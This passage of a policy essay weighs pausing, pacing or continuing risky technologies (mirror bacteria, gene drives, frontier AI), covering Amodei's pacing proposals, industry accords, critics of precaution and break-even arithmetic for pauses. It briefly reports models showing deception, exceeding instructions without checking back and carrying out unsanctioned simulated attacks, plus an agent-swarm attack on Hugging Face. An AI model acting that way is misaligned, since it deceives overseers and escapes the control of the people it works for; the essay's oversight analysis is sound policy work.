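Robinson's doubt about survival matters more because it concerns the harm itself. A mirror bacterium might starve, since much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. Supporters of a ban reply that some simple nutrients have no handedness and would feed either kind of organism. Reasoning alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how much a food shortage would slow the bacterium's growth and how much it would benefit from having no natural enemies. But someone who gave starvation a 90% chance would still face a 10% chance of something much worse than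 an ordinary pandemic, and would have little reason to take the risk.

The objection that a ban would sacrifice medical uses depends on what governments ban. A drug made from mirror molecules could last longer in a patient because the body's enzymes struggle to break them down. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Mirror cells might one day make large ones cheaply, so banning the cells would give up something, but this benefit is speculative and there may be other ways to get it.

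The boundary gets harder to draw as research gets closer to making a mirror cell, because some tools that would make mirror drugs cheaper would also bring a mirror organism closer. If governments ban only the last step, a determined laboratory could prepare everything else and then finish quickly, but banning much earlier steps would stop harmless and useful chemistry. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that making mirror bacteria was far beyond anyone's ability and that broad restrictions would hold back valuable research.

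His argument is a good reason to draw the line close to making a mirror cell, and to move it only if research gets near, but it is not a reason to make the cell. Mirror life is an unusually good candidate for a pause because people who disagree about the size of the danger can still agree that nobody gains much by taking the risk.

### Gene drives and releases into the wild

Governments have spent most of their time on a different kind of organism, those carrying gene drives, which people would release on purpose. A parent normally passes a given gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, in some cases to nearly all, so the gene can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against invasive species and the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. Critics fear that a drive could cross borders or damage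 ecosystems, and that nobody could undo its release.

The main forum for this dispute is the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, but the United States has not. In 2010 its members agreed to apply the precautionary approach to releasing "synthetic life, cell, or genome into the environment", and acknowledged that each country could suspend such releases under its own laws. Padma reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that the 2012 conference in Hyderabad again called for more precaution.

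In 2018 the members came closer to a moratorium on gene drives but stopped short of one. Their decision asked governments to consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a scientifically sound assessment of each case and with measures in place to manage the risks. It also asked them to obtain, where appropriate, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that might be affected. In a press release quoted by Intellectual Property Watch (2018), Guy Kastler of La Via Campesina, an international peasants' movement, said that the UN "should have decided a clear moratorium on gene drives".

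The 2018 decision lets each government decide for itself whether an assessment is good enough, whereas a moratorium would prevent any government from approving a release until all of them had agreed to lift it. This matters for an organism that spreads across borders, because under the 2018 decision a neighbouring country would have to live with the result of an assessment it had no part in.

Conservationists are just as divided. In October 2025, a proposed moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species failed by a single vote at a meeting in Abu Dhabi of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups. Members instead adopted a policy of judging each use on its own merits, with precaution, though it does not bind governments.

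The disagreement is partly about what happens to nature if people do nothing. The *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026), from a network that supports gene drive research, argues that engineered disease resistance could help amphibians and the endangered black-footed ferret. It describes gene drives against invasive species as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. When a species is already dying out, waiting can do as much irreversible harm as acting. But this argument doesn't support releasing a gene drive without good evidence that it works.

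### The biodiversity talks of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the convention's members could no longer agree whether to keep studying the subject. In 2022 they set up a group of experts to assess new developments. According to Third World Network, which campaigns for a precautionary approach and endorsed the 2012 declaration, the group's topics included gene drives, the use of AI in synthetic biology, and self-spreading vaccines for wild animals. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024) created a further expert group, whose report went to a meeting in Nairobi in July 2026.

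*CBD: Discussions inch forward on synthetic biology assessment* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2026), an account for Third World Network, describes the talks as deadlocked. India, Egypt, Russia and Costa Rica were among the countries calling for a precautionary approach. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed another expert group, which Panama considered a waste of resources. Australia and New Zealand had also proposed ending the process, while the European Union, Japan and Mexico broadly supported a new group.

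Sirinathsinghji and Lim say the experts' report revealed a serious lack of demonstrable benefits to biodiversity, and they blame commercial and vested interests for unverified claims. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) recorded that one of the experts was an inventor on an active gene drive patent, but its secretariat did not consider this or the other disclosures a barrier to taking part objectively.

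Negotiators had settled little when they sent the Convention on Biological Diversity's draft *Synthetic biology* (2026) on from Nairobi. They put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around the whole paragraph on taking a precautionary approach, including the choice between "reminds" and "urges". A footnote tied that approach to the Rio Declaration's weak version of the principle, and none of the bracketed options was a moratorium.

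The conference, known as COP17, met in Yerevan in October. The Convention on Biological Diversity's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), reports that countries adopted a decision on synthetic biology but does not describe its terms. Carbon Brief's detailed summary, *COP17* (2026), has no separate section on synthetic biology. A new moratorium would have been the field's biggest news in years, so its absence from both suggests that countries did not agree to one.

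The convention is poorly suited to mirror life in any case. Its members have mostly argued about the release of organisms, but the people worried about mirror bacteria want to stop anyone from making them, so a rule covering only release would come too late.

### Whether AI strengthens the case

Another possible reason for a pause is that AI could let people with little training do dangerous work in biology, and could help experts design organisms they could not have designed before. *AI is Changing the Pace and Scale of Biotechnology* (2026), from Bigger Conversation, a group concerned with food and farming, argues that AI is changing genetic engineering while environmental risks remain hard to predict and regulation is weakening.

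AI models have become good at answering questions about laboratory work. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in April 2025, scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

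But making an experiment work, unlike answering a question, takes skills that people usually learn by practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether AI helps novices with such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

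The trial is the better guide to what a beginner could do in 2025, because it measured laboratory work instead of knowledge. It is a poor guide to the end of 2026, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and newer ones are far more capable. So few people finished in either group that the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

AI companies have already taken precautions on incomplete evidence. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, but it released the model with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule this out. This follows the logic of the precautionary principle, though the safeguards are a much milder remedy than a pause.

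None of this strongly supports a general pause in synthetic biology. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic would ignore a moratorium, and could use techniques that scientists published long ago. The moratorium would mostly restrain people who obey rules, including vaccine developers. Better checks on who can order DNA would address the danger more directly.

The case for pausing AI is stronger, because a model's knowledge of biology tends to improve along with its general scientific ability. Pausing work on more capable models would limit how much the next generation could help with biological misuse. It would not affect models that people have already downloaded, whose safeguards they can often remove. If biological misuse were the only concern, governments could start by keeping dangerous material out of training data and stopping developers from releasing the most capable models for download.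 Those steps would leave most uses of AI alone, so the case for a complete halt still needs the argument about losing control of AI.

AI mainly affects how soon mirror life could be created. RAND's estimate of ten to 30 years depends on how quickly people can solve many hard problems in chemistry and biology, and AI that speeds up research could shorten it. AI could also reduce the skill required, so a ban that now affects a few specialised laboratories would later have to cover many more.

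## The case for slowing and supervising development instead of stopping it

Many people who take the risks of a technology seriously still want the work to continue, but more slowly or under closer supervision. In biology, a US presidential commission took roughly this view in December 2010. President Obama had asked for its advice in May, after Craig Venter's institute announced a bacterium controlled by a synthetic genome. The commission concluded that the government needed no new federal regulations but should exercise "prudent vigilance", as Cook reports in *Synthetic biology report under fire*. Officials would keep assessing the benefits and risks as the field developed. The commission thought many moral objections concerned things synthetic biologists could not yet do.

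Fifty-eight environmental, public interest and religious organisations replied that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle. They thought it had not properly reviewed the environmental risks, trusted suicide genes too much, and left industry to regulate itself. "Self-regulation equates to no regulation," said Eric Hoffman of Friends of the Earth, which later helped write the 2012 demand for a moratorium.

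The commission certainly rejected the strong version of the principle, because biologists could continue without first proving that their work was safe. It left room for the weak version, since a vigilant government can still act before the science is certain. But vigilance helps only if the people keeping watch know what would make them intervene, and the commission left that vague when it called for "prudent vigilance". That vagueness mattered less for engineered microbes, which companies introduced gradually, than it does for AI, where some developers now doubt that anyone watching could keep up with the technology.

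### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

The best-known case for pacing AI comes from Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would have to slow down. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calls on the whole industry to slow down. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. An earlier open letter, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, used the same phrase when it asked for government help to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier".

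Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

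Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception. Studying them to learn about alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

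He is probably right that alignment researchers have more to study now. But the 2023 open letter also called for time to write safety rules and set up regulators, and that work doesn't require a highly capable model. For instance, companies could have started letting in outside evaluators in 2023 and would have three years of practice by now.

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears could also turn the comparison with bacteria against Amodei, and say that studying today's models teaches us about as much about a superintelligence as studying bacteria teaches us about people. If so, an extra year of studying these models would be much less useful than Amodei hopes. It would be very useful if the same faults persist as models improve and the same fixes keep working. Nobody can fully test whether that will happen without building the more capable models.

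### The three steps and the response to them

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says people need not take strictly in order:

1. Frontier AI companies give teams of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.
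2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors can agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for its competitors. In October it announced that six METR staff had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

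The third step is much less certain. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of international agreement that Amodei considers possible. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

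Amodei's rivals responded quickly. Elon Musk agreed within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned, saying that the industry's leaders were "gambling with our lives", according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

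The technology commentator Michael Parekh names two more supporters in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026): Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. The others could easily agree because Amodei had not yet said how much anybody should slow down.

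### A speed limit in law

He gave some numbers on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
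- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic has granted voluntarily becomes compulsory for its competitors.
- **A speed limit.** Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing.** Models that pass certain capability thresholds cannot proceed to training or deployment without matching gains in safety and security.

The speed limit is the most unusual of these. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He does not want to stop companies from using AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, which they have long done. He suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

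The essay still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that it would be undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

That belief separates Amodei from the people who want a pause. He says the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed, and that with the right choices they can make it "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most of the problems of today's systems, but he does not think it will be enough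 for superintelligence.

The risk could be very high at every speed Amodei proposes, even though he is surely right that it depends on what people do. Similarly, surgeons' skill affects how many patients survive an operation, but some operations are too dangerous for even the best surgeon to attempt.

### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic announced several measures of its own along with the November essay. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it immediately. The company also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main reasons were to secure the model's weights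 (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, which Anthropic says it will extend if necessary.

More than 100 technical staff at Anthropic are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company could drop them.

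OpenAI had made a more visible sacrifice in September, when it cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported what it had done.

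Testers found a fault in Astra 6.1 and OpenAI held the model back, which is how supervision is supposed to work. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor under more financial pressure might have released the model anyway.

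The bar was also hard for outsiders to judge. That same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI said it would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model while it worked on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its customers waited a few weeks longer than planned.

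On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord is about frontier AI in general. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and describes four layers of control:

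- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company can improve its models. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows that legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Hoffman's complaint about self-regulation in synthetic biology applies here too. The outside auditors are better than a company checking itself,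 but the accord gives no official the power to punish a company that ignores them.

### Whether the proposals are self-serving

Amodei acknowledges that critics have long accused Anthropic of hype and of wanting rules that would suit it. They have some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic is one of the leading companies, and an agreed slowdown would make it harder for rivals to overtake it. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the share price rose by about 8% that morning.

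Anthropic's strategy is to build frontier AI carefully and so push its competitors to behave better, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can justify this strategy only if careful work makes the risk acceptably small, so Amodei has to believe that it does.

But self-interest alone doesn't explain some of the details. The proposed law would apply only at or near the frontier, so it would spare small newcomers, whom a company trying to shut out competition would want to burden. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the regulations. A six-week delay is a significant setback when, as he points out, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In any case, a proposal can benefit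 the person making it and still be a good idea, so it is more useful to ask how much the delays would improve safety.

### How much time a fixed delay gains

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, thinks 14-day delays would achieve very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic will be unable to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude models. If each generation waits 14 days, the total delay is 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who offers to slow down from 90 km/h to 50, when he ought to stop the car. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

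Even 84 days is an overestimate, as Häggström says, because he assumes that no progress happens during each wait. In fact, a company's researchers would carry on with the previous model. If the new model would let them work twice as fast, 14 days with the old model would achieve as much as seven days with the new one, so they would lose only seven days. In general, if a new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, a wait of *d* days delays research by *d*(1 − 1/*s*) days. For a model that speeds up research by a quarter, a 14-day wait delays research by less than three days.

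The same arithmetic is a problem for Amodei's proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 360 and 540 days, which is roughly the "extra year or two" he hopes for, but only if research stops completely during each wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published estimates from a more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It compares how far each measure would push back two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. These are median estimates, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain:

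| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day wait, applied throughout | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay slows progress by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If he is roughly right, neither waiting period gives alignment research the time Amodei says it needs, unless the agency makes the wait much longer. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, which would depend partly on China.

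Short delays also do little harm. The objection that slowing AI development would deprive the world of many cures is weak when the wait is only two weeks per model.

### What happens when the wait is over

Anthropic's 14-day wait, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, ends on a set date, whatever the company's testers have found by then. The company could still hold the model back for other reasons.

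The two-week wait still has some value. Testers have a chance to find serious faults before the model influences its successor. Safety researchers also have the best available model to themselves, which could help their work catch up a little with work on capabilities. And Lifland thinks it is useful for a company to practise this kind of restraint before it needs to hold back for longer. But none of these benefits is a reason to believe that the model is safe when the two weeks end.

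A pause can be made conditional on test results. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed such a scheme for companies that build frontier AI. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work, other developers would pause related work, and they would resume only once they had reached certain safety thresholds. Work would continue without delay if models passed their tests, but a failure could hold it up for years.

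The fifth principle of Amodei's proposed law works similarly, because a model that crosses a capability threshold cannot proceed until its safety has caught up. The company would face a pause with no fixed end, even though Amodei calls pausing undesirable. Under his 60 to 90 day wait, by contrast, work resumes unless the agency extends the wait, so a slow or timid agency would let work resume without anyone having shown that it was safe.

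Lifland is currently wary of such conditions because he thinks the science of assessing AI risks is so immature that decisions to block a model will inevitably involve contested judgement calls. He would rather cap the compute that companies can use for AI research and development. A cap or a fixed waiting period is easier to check than a claim about safety, because inspectors can measure computing power and time. But a company could comply with either for years without learning how to control the systems it was building.

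## The case for continuing and the cost of delay

Campaigners who want to stop AI and executives who want to slow it agree that developers should sometimes have to wait. Other writers think such waits should be rare. They argue that new technology has made people much safer and richer, and that delaying it leads to deaths, even though nobody can identify the victims. Many of them also fear that China would overtake any country that stopped.

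### Permissionless innovation and the proactionary principle

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues for permissionless innovation, which lets people try new technologies and business models without prior approval and has the authorities step in afterwards if something goes wrong. He predicts in *Permissionless Innovation* that societies that require approval in advance will get fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth. He blames a "precautionary mindset" that bases policy on "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios", a phrase quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He concedes in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that governments can mix the two approaches, but he thinks the legal default matters most. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, also recommends permissionless innovation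 for most AI.

The philosopher Max More offers a more detailed rule in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which came out of a summit his Extropy Institute held in 2004 to criticise the precautionary principle. More puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology, the reverse of the Wingspread statement. Under his rule, decision-makers have to count the benefits lost by giving up a technology as well as the harm it might do. They should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones, and consider a restriction only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable.

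The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). ITIF argues that most inventions do a lot of good and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and write narrow rules for the problems that remain. One of its examples is the radio chip in American passports. Privacy campaigners warned that the chips would turn passports into "terrorist beacons", but this never happened, and the chips now speed up border checks.

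All three positions rely on the claim that people make technology safe by using it. Engineers learned to build safer cars by studying crashes, many of which they could not have predicted. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called the opposite policy "trial without error". He warned that "existing hazards will continue to cause harm" if people make fewer trials, a passage that the libertarian magazine Reason applies to AI. A ban on self-driving cars, for instance, would prevent the crashes they cause, but human drivers would continue to crash. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) supports this with a formal model. If regulators discover the harms of AI mainly by watching people use it, faster adoption is generally better because they find problems sooner.

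Critics of precaution also say that temporary restrictions tend to become permanent, because voters rarely blame an official for delaying a cure as they would for approving a disaster. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes how this could happen with AI. The people who decide when to end a pause will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting another few years will seem reasonable to them, and their successors may feel the same. Katja Grace replies that people will not forget about something so useful, which is plausible where countries compete but less so under a single world authority. As a practical remedy, More proposes setting a date in advance for reconsidering each restriction, which would also suit a pause on AI.

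Opponents of a pause also argue that existential scenarios are speculative, while the cures a pause would delay are real. In 2019 ITIF called Elon Musk's warnings about AI "nonsense". It quoted a robotics executive who thought a scientist was as likely to build a murderous superintelligence as someone was to accidentally build a space station out of Lego. That comparison is less convincing now, because AI agents broke into real companies' computers in 2026.

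The cures expected from advanced AI are also a forecast, since nobody knows which diseases it would cure or when. The economist Charles Jones argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that the benefits and dangers go together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a decade can't consistently dismiss the danger as science fiction.

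### Golden rice and the lives lost to precaution

ITIF's best evidence that precaution causes deaths is research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that delayed approving them. Golden rice is the most famous example. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced it in 2000, after adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice for years.

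Estimates of the harm caused by the delay in introducing golden rice differ enormously. In 2013 the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg blamed opponents of genetic modification for a 12-year delay during which, he wrote, about eight million children died of vitamin A deficiency. But that figure includes every child who died of the deficiency, wherever they lived and whether or not they ate rice. A study in *The Lancet Global Health* later attributed about 106,000 child deaths to the deficiency in 2013, less than a sixth of the yearly number Lomborg implied. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. If each child who died lost 60 years of life, that would be roughly 23,000 deaths.

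People also disagree about whether precaution caused the delay. The first golden rice contained too little beta-carotene to be much use, and its developers didn't have a much richer version until 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that the rice yielded less in trials than local varieties. The researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover concluded that problems like these had delayed it more than activists had. Supporters reply that strict rules also slowed the breeding. Precaution has certainly played a part more recently. The Philippines approved golden rice for cultivation in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024, citing the precautionary principle.

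Precaution over golden rice probably led to deaths, but far fewer than Lomborg's well-known figure suggests. Counting every death during an AI pause as caused by the pause would repeat his mistake. We can also learn little from golden rice about technologies that could cause irreversible harm, because farmers could have stopped planting it if it had turned out to be bad for people.

### When the first mistake is final

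Critics of precaution accept that it suits some technologies, but they disagree about which. Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, calls nuclear power "the ultimate example" of an industry that precaution destroyed. He exaggerates, since reactors still supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. ITIF, by contrast, thinks precaution makes sense for nuclear power because a mistake could be catastrophic.

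If Yudkowsky is right that nobody would get a second attempt at superintelligence, we can't rely on the history of cars and aircraft as a guide, because each crash killed a limited number of people and engineers could then redesign the machine. Gans also finds that the case for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse it.

Thierer would allow some form of precaution against harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible and catastrophic, but many people who worry about it don't think it is highly probable. If a harm has to meet all five conditions, a 10% chance of extinction would not justify any precaution. That can't be right, since hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. A sensible rule would lower the required probability as the harm gets worse, as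 Wareham and Nardini propose for synthetic biology.

A defender of permissionless innovation could reply that developers won't build superintelligence all at once. They release a series of models and can study the mistakes each one makes. They learned from one such mistake, the attack on Hugging Face. This is a good argument for letting people use today's AI widely, but a much weaker one for building the first system that can resist correction.

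### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths worldwide. A one-year pause would then lead to 30 million more deaths, or 0.375% of the eight billion people alive. Extinction would kill all eight billion, so reducing its probability by 0.375 percentage points would save 30 million lives on average. Counting only people now alive, a one-year pause would therefore save as many lives as it loses if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.6%.

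The table shows how this figure changes with the length of the pause and the number of deaths AI would avert. The last row assumes that AI would prevent practically every death, using Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

| Deaths averted per year | One-year pause | Five-year pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.06 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 30 million | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
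| 62 million | 0.8 points | 3.9 points | 7.8 points |

These figures count every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI would give each of them another ten years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. If we count years of life instead of deaths, a one-year pause would break even at about 0.1 points instead of 0.4. If AI could reverse ageing, the figure would go back up to about 0.4, because preventing a death from ageing and preventing a death from extinction would each save centuries of life.

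The example also assumes that AI would start saving lives as soon as it existed. New medicines have to go through trials, and Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. He worries that new drugs will overwhelm regulators and wants them to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. If drugs are already waiting for approval, a pause on new AI models would delay fewer cures, because trials would continue and researchers could still use existing models. Faster approval could also deliver the same medicines sooner without anyone building a more dangerous AI.

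A pause can save lives only if it reduces the risk of extinction and doesn't just postpone it. If the risk is 5% before a one-year pause and still 5% when work resumes, 30 million people will have died in the meantime. Everyone else will have had an extra year, which is worth something, but they will be no more likely to survive.

How much a pause reduces the risk depends on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research progresses. Suppose researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 10%, a one-year pause removes one percentage point, more than twice the reduction needed to save as many lives as the delay loses. If it starts at 2%, the same pause removes only 0.2 points and loses more lives than it saves. If alignment research is making no progress, a short pause achieves very little, however high the risk is. Someone who believes that should either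 ask for a pause long enough to find a new approach or oppose building superintelligence at all.

### People now alive and future generations

The break-even example leaves out everyone not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts all the people who might ever live. He supposes that humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about ten trillion stars, and that an average star could support ten billion people. On those assumptions, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settlement.

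Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of these lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. At that rate, a one-year pause would break even if it reduced the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. That reduction is nearly four million times smaller than the one needed in the example that counts only people now alive.

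The conclusion depends on caring about possible people roughly as much as real ones. Many philosophers reject that and think extinction is bad mainly because it harms the people it kills. Bostrom said in 2003 that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits of new technology arrived. His 2026 paper tries to weigh them.

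In that paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and he objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette. He assumes that the average person has another 40 years to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence at once would then lead to a higher average life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

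Few people would accept a 96% chance of everyone dying in return for a 4% chance of living for centuries. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom therefore works out how long to wait if safety research removes a fixed share of the risk each year. This table gives some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
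|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are longest when the risk is high and research is making steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish their work, and if it is very slow, waiting gains little.

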